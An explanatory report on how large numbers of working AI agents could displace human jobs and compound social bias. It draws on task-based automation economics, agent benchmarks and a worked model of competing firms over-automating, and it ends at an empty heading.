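# How large numbers of AI agents could make people redundant and reinforce social bias

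## What the two harms are and how harmless agents could cause them

AI agents are computer systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools or taking actions, with little human direction. Most run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and do office tasks, and their use has grown fast since late 2024. Since 2023, researchers have warned that very large numbers of agents could do harm even if every one of them works properly. People could lose jobs and other roles to agents, and existing social bias could grow as agents repeat the same judgements across thousands of separate decisions. Both harms can happen without a rogue agent, a criminal user or a software fault, so they are hard to notice and to blame on anyone.

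### Agents, chatbots and scoring algorithms

A chatbot asked about a lost parcel will explain how refunds work. An agent with access to the shop's systems can look up the order, check the courier's tracking page, issue the refund and email the customer. The difference is mostly in their tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by what they allow. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance.

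In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it can pursue harder goals in more complicated surroundings, cope better with surprises and work with less supervision. Their example is an assistant that, when asked for help baking a chocolate cake tonight, works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe.

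Scoring algorithms, which are older and simpler than agents, take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a number or a label, such as a credit score or a ranking of job applications. A clerk or a fixed rule then acts on the result. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, point to two differences between agents and these algorithms. People give an agent a task without telling it how to do it, and the agent may then work for a long time in an open-ended setting with nobody intervening.

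These distinctions matter because the evidence often concerns something other than agents. Much of the deployment evidence on bias comes from scoring algorithms. Much of the employment evidence covers generative AI in general, including chatbots, and Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate chatbots from agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 per cent of the population, but that figure includes people who use only chatbots. Such evidence is still useful. If an agent ranks job applications as one step of a longer task, research on older ranking software is relevant to that step. Findings about chatbots may understate the effect of agents on jobs, since someone still has to carry out what a chatbot suggests.

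### Redundancy, bias and system-level harm

Human redundancy is the loss of a role a person used to fill. The role may be a paid job, a check on decisions or a voluntary contribution. For example, a dental surgery might cut its receptionist's job after an agent takes over the bookings. This would save a salary, but patients would lose the person who knew when to fit in a child with toothache.

Bias here means a systematic difference in how members of social groups are judged or treated that the purpose of the decision does not justify. For example, a landlord's AI agent shows bias if it takes a day longer to reply to people with foreign-sounding names when their enquiries are otherwise the same. Rejecting applicants for a delivery driving job because they have no driving licence is not bias, since the job requires one. Bias is amplified when it becomes larger or more widespread than it was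 in the original data, person or single model.

A system-level harm comes from many agents or decisions together and may be invisible in any one of them. For example, navigation apps may each send their driver down a quiet side street because that route is fastest. Each recommendation is sound, but together they jam the street, and children stop playing there. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes the general case, in which the "systems themselves might work exactly as designed" while their combined effect is one that nobody intended. The term includes harms that build up while everything keeps running, so it is broader than "systemic risk", which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) traces to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of a whole market.

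A benign agent does what its user asked, without malice, misuse or malfunction, but it can still be biased. A manager who asks for ten good candidates and gets them has no complaint, and the pattern in who gets left out may show only after several hundred such lists.

### From harmless parts to a harmful whole

Sensible decisions can add up to a bad result when they impose costs on others, which economists call externalities. Shavit and colleagues imagine coding agents that work very fast but occasionally leave serious security holes. A software company suspects that its rival is using them unsupervised. It would rather check the code carefully, but it fears losing customers, so it stops checking too. Every firm ends up with vulnerable software that none of them wanted, and some of the harm falls on customers whose data leak. Layoffs can work the same way, since a worker who loses a salary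 also stops spending it at other firms.

Agents can also cause harm by sharing the same errors. Copying software costs almost nothing, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Agents at twenty different companies may therefore run on the same model. Suppose a capable applicant has a five-year gap in her work history. Twenty human recruiters would probably disagree about how much the gap matters, but if twenty agents all mark her down for it in the same way, she gets twenty rejections. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this dependence on the same or similar algorithms. How similarly such agents behave in practice is an open question. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that copies of one system can have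 different tools and can behave differently under different instructions.

Outputs can also feed back into later decisions. The same 2024 paper describes an agent that screens applicants, interviews them, makes the final choice and then analyses how its hires perform. Suppose the agent starts with a slight preference for graduates of a few universities. Those graduates get the jobs, some do well, and the company records their successes. It has no performance records for the people the agent rejected, so its data would not show that the preference was a mistake.

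The last example involves both harms. In many companies, the person who might have questioned the pattern is a recruiter, whose job is one of those the agent takes over.

### A warning that ran ahead of its evidence

In 2023 Chan and colleagues made clear that they were anticipating harms, from systems that had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". Their example of growing agency was a program that could partly automate a literature review. They expected the harms to be delayed and spread across society, often falling on marginalised people whom nobody had considered. They also expected people to lose collective decision-making power and control to concentrate in a few hands. They argued this because simpler algorithms had already caused diffuse and long-term harm, and because companies and armies had strong incentives to build more capable agents. These are decent reasons to start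 looking for such harms, but they don't show how large the harms would be.

The OpenAI paper, written when GPT-4 was current, made the argument in more detail in its section on indirect impacts, which covers the collective effects of using many systems. Shavit and colleagues reasoned that agents can adapt to unexpected conditions and gather context, so more work becomes routine enough to automate. They thought this might displace large numbers of workers or make their skills less rare, but might also raise productivity and help people train for new jobs. They did not say which effect would be larger. On bias, they warned that prejudices in widely used training data could lead every agent to reinforce the same stereotype about the same group, turning one system's behaviour into a "society-wide harm".

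Most of the support for this was hypothetical. In one scenario, a lender's chatbot fails on 1 per cent of cases, so the lender keeps only a small staff to handle them. Then a rare fault shared by all the chatbots takes them down at once, and lending stops. The scenario illustrates how a staff cut to match ordinary failures is too small to cover for a widespread one. The paper did cite one relevant finding, that malicious prompts which corrupt one language model can also corrupt others trained in a similar way. This is evidence that the models share weaknesses, but it doesn't establish whether they also share prejudices.

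By 2024 the discussion had turned to why such harms would be hard to see. Chan and colleagues called an impact diffuse if it is hard to observe and shows mostly in the aggregate. Bias in their hypothetical hiring agent could become entrenched inside a company, and its worst consequences might be visible only across many companies. They mentioned job displacement briefly. Their real example of automated systems setting each other off was the "flash crash" of 2010, which involved trading algorithms far simpler than today's agents. They acknowledged that agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to provide basic information about who was using agents and for what. Without such records, a lack of documented harm does little to justify either reassurance or alarm.

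*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed similar worries, including declining skills, dependence on agents and significant effects on labour.

Hammond and colleagues gave the fullest account in 2025. Much safety research tries to make an agent "aligned", meaning that it acts on the values and preferences of the person it works for. They argued that this is not enough, because capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes together. On bias, they start from the fact that many decisions are all-or-nothing (you get the flat or you don't), so perfect fairness is often impossible and designers accept a small amount of unfairness. When several systems decide independently, these small amounts can all fall on the same people, though they don't have to. They add that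 systems designed to decide cooperatively could sometimes cancel out one another's unfairness, so compounding is a risk of uncoordinated design rather than an inevitable result.

The paper also reports some small experiments with GPT-3.5, already an old model by then. In one, one copy of the model was trained on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works well on its own, but together the two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. This may be the clearest demonstration that harmless agents can cause harm together, though the paper describes it as a simple experiment that may not reflect real traffic.

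In the other experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered ten factual questions about each. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Hammond and colleagues took the result to suggest that chains of AI rewriting can amplify both errors and biases. But the questions tested only facts, so their claim about bias was an extrapolation. Their report acknowledged that groups of advanced agents were rare and that most of the risks it described had not yet emerged.

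The last of these early works is *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide published in April 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It lists mass labour displacement among the harms that might appear only once agents are widely used, but does not estimate its size. The closest it comes to evidence is a statement from Klarna, a payments company, that its agents were doing the customer service work of about 700 full-time employees with no drop in customer satisfaction. In tests, however, agents kept up with people on tasks of about half an hour but completed fewer than a fifth of those that take a person an hour or more. Workers with longer tasks therefore had some protection, but only for a short time, because the guide also cites research in which the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. On that trend, one hour in April 2025 becomes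 about seven hours by December 2026.

### How many agents are in use, and for what

Nobody has a reliable count of agents. The best public figures track the tools that developers publish for them. Stein examined 177,436 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, reports that in roughly a year the number of tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads from 80,000 to 14 million.

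Software development and other IT work account for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Agents are also increasingly used to take actions rather than look things up. Action tools rose from about a quarter of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Finance is small but growing quickly, with tool packages that can make payments increasing from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. About half of all use is in the United States, although the location data come from a download site with mostly Western users.

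*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of agents inside an organisation: help-desk agents that reset passwords, coding agents that edit files and run commands, personal agents that coordinate tasks in the background, and "orchestrators" that assign work to specialised agents across departments.

A download does not prove that an agent used the tool, and these numbers leave out private tools inside companies. Still, the concentration in software suggests that programming is the first place to look for effects on jobs, and that public tool data will reveal little about bias in hiring or housing. In March 2026, Stein described the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical". The study measured tools and downloads and did not test for lost jobs or biased decisions, so this description was a reading of the existing research.

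In 2024 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, predicted that a billion AI agents would be in service by the end of fiscal year 2026. That deadline fell on 31 January 2026, since Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives 31 October 2026 as the end of the third quarter of fiscal 2027. No published count shows whether the world had a billion agents by then.

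According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), Salesforce reported that its agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis. A billion agents would have averaged about seven tasks each over those three months, so either Salesforce's customers run far fewer than a billion agents or most of their agents are idle. Still, Salesforce says the average number of agents per customer organisation nearly tripled over a year.

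Counting agents would be unreliable, because one agent can start several others to handle parts of a job. Counting tasks is a better way to judge either harm, but only if someone also records what the tasks were. Salesforce counts any discrete piece of work an agent completes as a task, whether or not a person used to do it.

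## How agents take over tasks, and when that removes jobs

An agent can do a task without anyone losing their job. Perhaps nobody did the task before, or the person who did it has plenty of other work. Economists who study automation therefore start with tasks, and then ask when fewer tasks for people lead to fewer jobs.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents the economic model usually used as a starting point, in which production is a range of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A job is a set of these tasks. A payroll clerk, for example, enters hours, works out deductions, answers questions from staff and reminds managers to approve overtime. Software might take over the deductions and leave the clerk the rest.

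In this model, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take tasks from people. It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do. New tasks can also bring labour back, as website design did after the web was invented. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

A simple model shows how these effects trade off. Tasks are numbered from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task up to I, and people do the rest. If each task receives an equal share of spending, people's share of income is N − I. For example, if N is 1 and I is 0.3, wages make up 70 per cent of income. Automation that raises I to 0.5 cuts that share to 50 per cent, so the total wage bill falls unless the value of output rises by at least 40 per cent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1 and the oldest tasks disappear,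 labour's share recovers to 60 per cent.

In this model, automation always lowers labour's share of income, but it lowers total demand for labour only if it raises output too little. Workers therefore fare worst with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", machines just good enough to replace people but hardly any cheaper. An example would be a phone agent that costs 95 per cent as much as the call centre it replaces.

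New tasks for workers don't always appear as fast as automation takes over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) and slower productivity growth.

### When an agent takes the whole chain

Older software mostly did one task at a time, and people did the work in between. To settle an insurance claim for a burst pipe, for example, somebody has to read the form, check the policy, ask for photographs, get an estimate and authorise the payment. A program that reads forms speeds up one of these steps, but a clerk still carries the case from each step to the next, and may notice that the photographs show a different kitchen. This connecting work is often the reason the job exists, though it rarely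 appears in the job description.

An agent can do both the separate steps of a claims clerk's job and the work that connects them, which removes one of the clerk's main protections against being replaced. When software only reads forms, more claims reach the point where somebody has to judge them, so the clerk's judgement becomes more valuable. If an agent also judges the claims, the clerk has no remaining task that could become more valuable.

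However, errors build up over a chain of steps. An agent that gets each of five steps right 90 per cent of the time will get the whole claim right only about 59 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent and it never goes back to fix them. The insurer would need people to find the other 41 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the agent would get about 95 per cent of claims right. A modest improvement in each step can determine whether a department needs a full staff of checkers or one person to handle the odd cases.

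People are already handing long chains of work to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Managing several agents is a new task for people, which is consistent with the model, but one manager may now coordinate work that several colleagues used to do. The researchers all worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, and the eight-hour figure is based on tasks users requested, some of which the agents may not have finished.

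### Cheaper services and the demand for labour

Whether jobs survive depends heavily on how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand (e). When the price falls by 1 per cent, people buy about 1 per cent more if e is 1, and about 2 per cent more if e is 2.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose labour is the only cost of a service. Agents take over 60 per cent of the labour and do it for 70 per cent less than people cost, while people do the other 40 per cent at the old cost. Each unit of the service then costs 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 of what it did. If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 0.58 of its old level. Customers buy 0.58^(−e) times as much as before, and each unit needs only 0.4 times as much human labour. Compared with its old level,

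employment = 0.4 × 0.58^(−e)

In the last column of the table, firms keep half the saving as profit, so the price falls only to 0.79.

| Price elasticity (e) | Quantity sold, full saving passed on | Employment, full saving passed on | Employment, half passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 1.19 | 0.64 |

If firms pass on the full saving, employment stays level when e is about 1.7. If they pass on half, e has to be about 3.9, so the same agents doing the same tasks could create jobs in a competitive industry and destroy them in one with little competition. The size of the saving matters just as much. If the agents were only 10 per cent cheaper than people, the price would fall to 0.94 and e would have to be about 15 to keep employment level. Few services, if any, have demand that responds so strongly to price, which is why so-so technologies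 are so bad for workers.

Real elasticities vary a lot. Most households need one tax return a year at any price, so cheaper returns would mostly mean fewer tax preparers. Small businesses that could never afford custom software might order a lot of it if it became cheaper. Even strong demand tends to weaken once people have what they want. The formula also assumes that people keep 40 per cent of the work on every extra unit sold, but that share would shrink if the agents improved.

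Job losses in one industry need not reduce employment across the whole economy. If e, the price elasticity of demand, is below 1, customers spend less in total on the service when its price falls. They can spend the savings on other things, which creates work in other industries, though that is little help to a 58-year-old tax preparer who has lost their job. A single firm can also win customers from its rivals by cutting prices, so it may automate and hire at the same time, even as its industry sheds staff.

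### Why junior workers may be affected first

One argument that junior workers will lose out first is that they rely more on codified knowledge, the kind written down in textbooks, manuals and worked examples. More experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they pick up by doing the job and often can't put into words. Language models learn mostly from text, so they are likely to be stronger on codified knowledge. A new accountant knows the rules on depreciation, but doesn't yet know that a certain client always forgets to mention its second warehouse. Her work therefore overlaps with an agent's more than her boss's does.

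In Enrique Ide's economic model, from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), AI lets senior workers do more by themselves, so they need fewer beginners. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), describe training as a trade in which novices in fields such as law and consulting do routine work for experts in exchange for being taught. If AI does that work more cheaply, novices have less to offer, and some may never get the training.

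Junior jobs are also easier to cut, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Payroll records would then show fewer young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while older colleagues keep their jobs.

The argument is plausible but could fail in several ways. An agent can give a beginner the advice a veteran would have given, which makes the veteran's expertise less scarce, and in Ide's model AI assistants can make up for some of the lost learning. Companies also increasingly record what experienced staff do, such as support calls and code reviews, and a model trained on those records could learn some of what nobody wrote in a manual. Juniors are also paid less, so a firm might prefer a beginner with a good agent to someone with fifteen years' experience.

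### Whether human work keeps its value

It remains unclear how long people will keep finding tasks that they do better or more cheaply than machines. Optimists point out that they always have so far. When automation makes one part of production cheap, the remaining parts become scarce, and people can charge more for doing them. If agents handled every step of an insurance claim except climbing onto the roof to inspect it, roof inspectors could charge more. Some customers also want a person to do the work, at least in a nursery or a hospice. And computing power is limited, so even if AI could do every task, its owners might leave a lot of work to people and use the AI for something more profitable.

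Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this last idea to its extreme. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, such as reducing existential risks, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) summarized this as meaning that most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing.

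People would still have jobs in this world, but their wages would converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, since nobody would have a reason to pay a person more than that. Output would grow with computing power while the amount of human labour hardly changed, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero and nearly all the gains would go to the owners of the computers. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units and computing adds another 100. If computing's contribution grows to 9,900, labour's share falls from half to 1 per cent without any worker taking a pay cut.

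Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (*Discussion*, 2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and describe his results as predictions about a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. Neither condition holds today, so Restrepo's paper is a better guide to where the economy might end up than to the next few years.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change as automation moves from simple tasks to more complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how quickly automation frees up workers and how quickly investment in capital, such as buildings and machines, makes the remaining human work more productive. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall well before that point if automation frees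 up workers faster than investment can make use of them.

The optimists and Korinek therefore disagree mainly about whether there is such a limit and how fast machines are approaching it. History can't settle whether the limit exists, because no earlier machine came close to doing everything people do. Tests of what agents can do give some evidence of how fast machines are approaching it.

### What agents complete unaided

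The Remote Labor Index, one of the most demanding public benchmarks, tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its 240 projects, which came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and range from sound effects to architectural drawings. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

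In the first *Remote Labor Index* results, published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 less than a year later. The newest scores from Scale Labs are 21.25 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 20.83 per cent (about one project fewer) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.92 per cent for Fable 5.1.

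Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The early agents had at most $30 to spend on each project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But a business would give an agent those advantages too, and an eightfold rise in about a year is very fast.

Across the index's freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less successful on projects that take people longer. This is evidence against the idea that longer tasks protect workers, which came mostly from tests in software. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

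Results for text-based office work show a similar lack of sharp boundaries. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI mostly improves gradually on many tasks at once, rather than in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 job tasks. They chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't cover whole jobs.

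AI companies have also published figures on their own staff's work, in which agents do much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed on 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people tend to hand over what they expect an agent to manage, so the agents' success rate on all of the researchers' work would probably be lower.

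Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a stock market listing. An amended filing puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90 per cent, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The filing also shows that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

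Together, Anthropic's two numbers suggest that its demand for code is very elastic, since the company used far more code when it became far cheaper to produce. But an AI company racing its competitors may want more code than almost anyone else, and nobody knows how much of the extra code was worth having. Writing a large share of the code also doesn't mean doing a large share of an engineer's job, which includes deciding what to build and finding out why it broke.

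### Why a success rate is not a job-loss rate

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with clients, physical work or a long wait to see whether the result was any good, so a score of 21 per cent does not mean that a fifth of remote jobs are gone. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue more broadly that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession. An actual job also includes work that comes before the brief, such as finding out what the client wants.

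Somebody also has to check the results, and this can cost more than the agent saves. In one project on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but an evaluator had to open the model file to discover that it contained a misshapen block. An automated judge could not replace human evaluators, because it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects while they passed 6.25 per cent.

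An invented example shows how checking affects jobs. A client can pay a freelancer $200 for a project, or she can first try an agent, which costs $50 plus $20 worth of her own time to check its work. If the agent fails, she still has to pay the freelancer. With a success rate of 21 per cent, trying the agent first costs her $70 + 0.79 × $200 = $228 on average, so she goes straight to the freelancer and the agent takes no work. Once the success rate passes 35 per cent, trying the agent first becomes cheaper, and the freelancer abruptly loses more than a third of her orders. Steady progress like that found by Mertens and colleagues could therefore cause sudden job losses, though clients with different costs would switch at different times.

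A success rate can also understate the loss of work. An agent gets no credit on the index for a project that is three-quarters finished, but a designer who starts from that draft may need two days instead of five. Many clients also don't need professional quality, and a café owner may accept a slightly flawed logo for $5.

Demand for the remaining work can change at the same time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This looks like the reinstatement effect, and Upwork is also the marketplace that supplied the index's projects. But an illustrator who has lost logo work may not be the person hired to set up a company's agents.

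## Why competing firms may replace more workers than is good for them

A firm that replaces a worker with an agent keeps the whole saving. But the worker was also a customer, and when she spends less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which this is enough reason for competing firms to keep automating past the point that is best for their own profits, even though they all foresee the damage.

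### What one firm saves and what the others lose

The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. People do all the tasks at first, and each firm then chooses what share, α, to hand over to AI. For each task a firm automates, one worker loses their job.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 10 |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
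| s = w − c | Saving on each automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more | 1 |

In the example, a laid-off worker loses a wage of 1 and recovers 0.3 of it. She would have spent half of the remaining 0.7 on the sector's products, so the sector's sales fall by 0.35. The ten firms share those sales equally, so the firm that laid her off loses only 0.035 in sales while saving 0.7.

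Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α, fitting AI to one more task costs it kα. It stops when this cost uses up the rest of its gain from the task, which is the saving minus its own part of the lost sales:

kα = s − ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, to make their total profit as large as possible, they would count all of the lost sales:

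α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between these two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. (The formulas apply as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1.)

With the numbers in the table, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, though 35 per cent would be best for all of them. If every firm automates the same share α, its profit changes by sα − ℓα − kα²/2 for each task it started with. At 35 per cent, the gain over no automation is about 0.061. At 66.5 per cent it is only about 0.012, so competition removes roughly four-fifths of the gain. Workers' total income falls to about 76 per cent of its old level when firms automate 35 per cent of tasks, and to about 53 per cent when they automate 66.5 per cent.

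### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose one firm understands this and considers stopping at 35 per cent automation. The table below compares its profit per task with what it would earn if no firm automated, depending on what its nine rivals do.

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

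The firm is better off by about 0.05 if it automates more, whatever its rivals do, so automating more is what economists call a dominant strategy. The rivals' layoffs cut the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates more, so holding back only costs it money. A promise among the firms to automate less wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it even if the others kept it.

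More competition makes this worse. A monopolist bears all the lost sales itself, so it automates only 35 per cent. Two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and the share approaches 70 per cent as the number of firms grows.

If AI gets cheaper, firms automate more, but the level of automation that is best for them jointly rises by the same amount, so the gap between the two stays the same. If AI also produces more per task than a person, the gap widens. Each firm then has an extra reason to automate, because it can outproduce its rivals and take their customers if it automates more than they do. When all the firms do this, none of them gains customers, and total spending is no higher than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that they measure welfare in money, which understates the benefit of having more goods at lower prices.

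### Why other remedies fall short

A policy can close the gap only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job, doesn't do this. It gives customers more to spend, so every firm earns more, but each firm's extra earnings are the same however many tasks it automates. The payment can even widen the gap by making the industry profitable enough to attract more firms.

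A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30 per cent of a firm's profit, the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after tax.

Retraining reduces the harm because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If workers recovered 60 per cent of their lost wages instead of 30, the gap in the example would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 18. Firms would automate slightly more, 68 per cent of tasks, but each layoff would do less damage, so the jointly best share would rise to 50 per cent. The gap closes completely only if workers recover all their lost wages.

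If firms share profits with workers, the workers spend some of that money in the sector. But even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate almost 64 per cent of tasks, because half of the workers' spending goes to other sectors and rival firms get most of the rest. No firm would choose to share its profits, because it would get back only a small part of what it gave away.

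Bargaining doesn't solve the problem either. Workers can negotiate severance pay with their own employer, but rival firms, which bear most of the lost sales, have no part in that negotiation. If five of the ten firms agreed among themselves to limit automation, they would cut it to 52.5 per cent, while the other five would stay at 66.5 per cent and gain the extra sales. Firms also can't easily check how much their rivals have automated.

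Falling wages would make people cheaper to keep, which would weaken the incentive to automate. However, that incentive would disappear only when the people still in work earned no more than the cost of AI.

### What an automation tax would do

The remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales other firms lose when that task is automated. Economists often recommend this kind of tax, called a Pigouvian tax, for pollution. In the example, the tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.315, almost a third of the wage, and it lowers every firm's automation rate to 35 per cent.

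Whether firms benefit depends on how the government uses the tax revenue. If it returns the money to them in equal shares, each firm gets the full gain of 0.061. If they get nothing back, they end up 0.049 worse off than with no automation and would prefer the untaxed race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider it more natural to spend the money on the laid-off workers, through wage insurance or retraining, which would reduce the lost sales and allow a lower tax later. But in the example, only half of that money would come back to the firms as sales, so they would have much less reason to support the tax.

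Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also overstate their case when they write that only such a tax reaches the best outcome. A subsidy of 0.315 for every task a firm leaves to people would change the firm's choice in exactly the same way, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

The tax stops being useful if AI becomes very easy to adopt. If k fell to 0.3 in the example, full automation would be best for the firms jointly, so there would be no excess automation to correct. Workers' income would still have fallen by 70 per cent. For this case the paper recommends a basic income funded by a profit tax, although it rejects both policies as cures for over-automation.

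Current proposals are much weaker than the tax in the model. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several from the United States, including a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill. If tokens were the whole cost of an automated task in the example, his surcharge would add 0.03, less than a tenth of the model's tax. The surcharge would also apply when a nurse asks a chatbot to explain a form, whereas the model's tax applies only when AI replaces someone.

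Replacement would be hard to measure directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of what firms buy. This might work for a bank that halves its staff, but a start-up that has used agents since its first day has no old jobs to count. One loose precedent is South Korea's so-called robot tax, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as working through a tax credit for investment in automation. The paper cites research suggesting that the tax may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

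A tax in one country could also push automation abroad. The authors accept this problem and suggest international coordination or border charges like those for carbon.

The newsletter Unpopular Front criticizes the tax from the left as "kind of milquetoast". It argues that if competition forces firms into destructive investments, society should have a say in the investments themselves. In the model, though, the right tax leads to the same amount of automation as the firms would choose jointly. An argument for going further has to depend on things the model leaves out, such as who should own the AI.

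### Do the assumptions hold?

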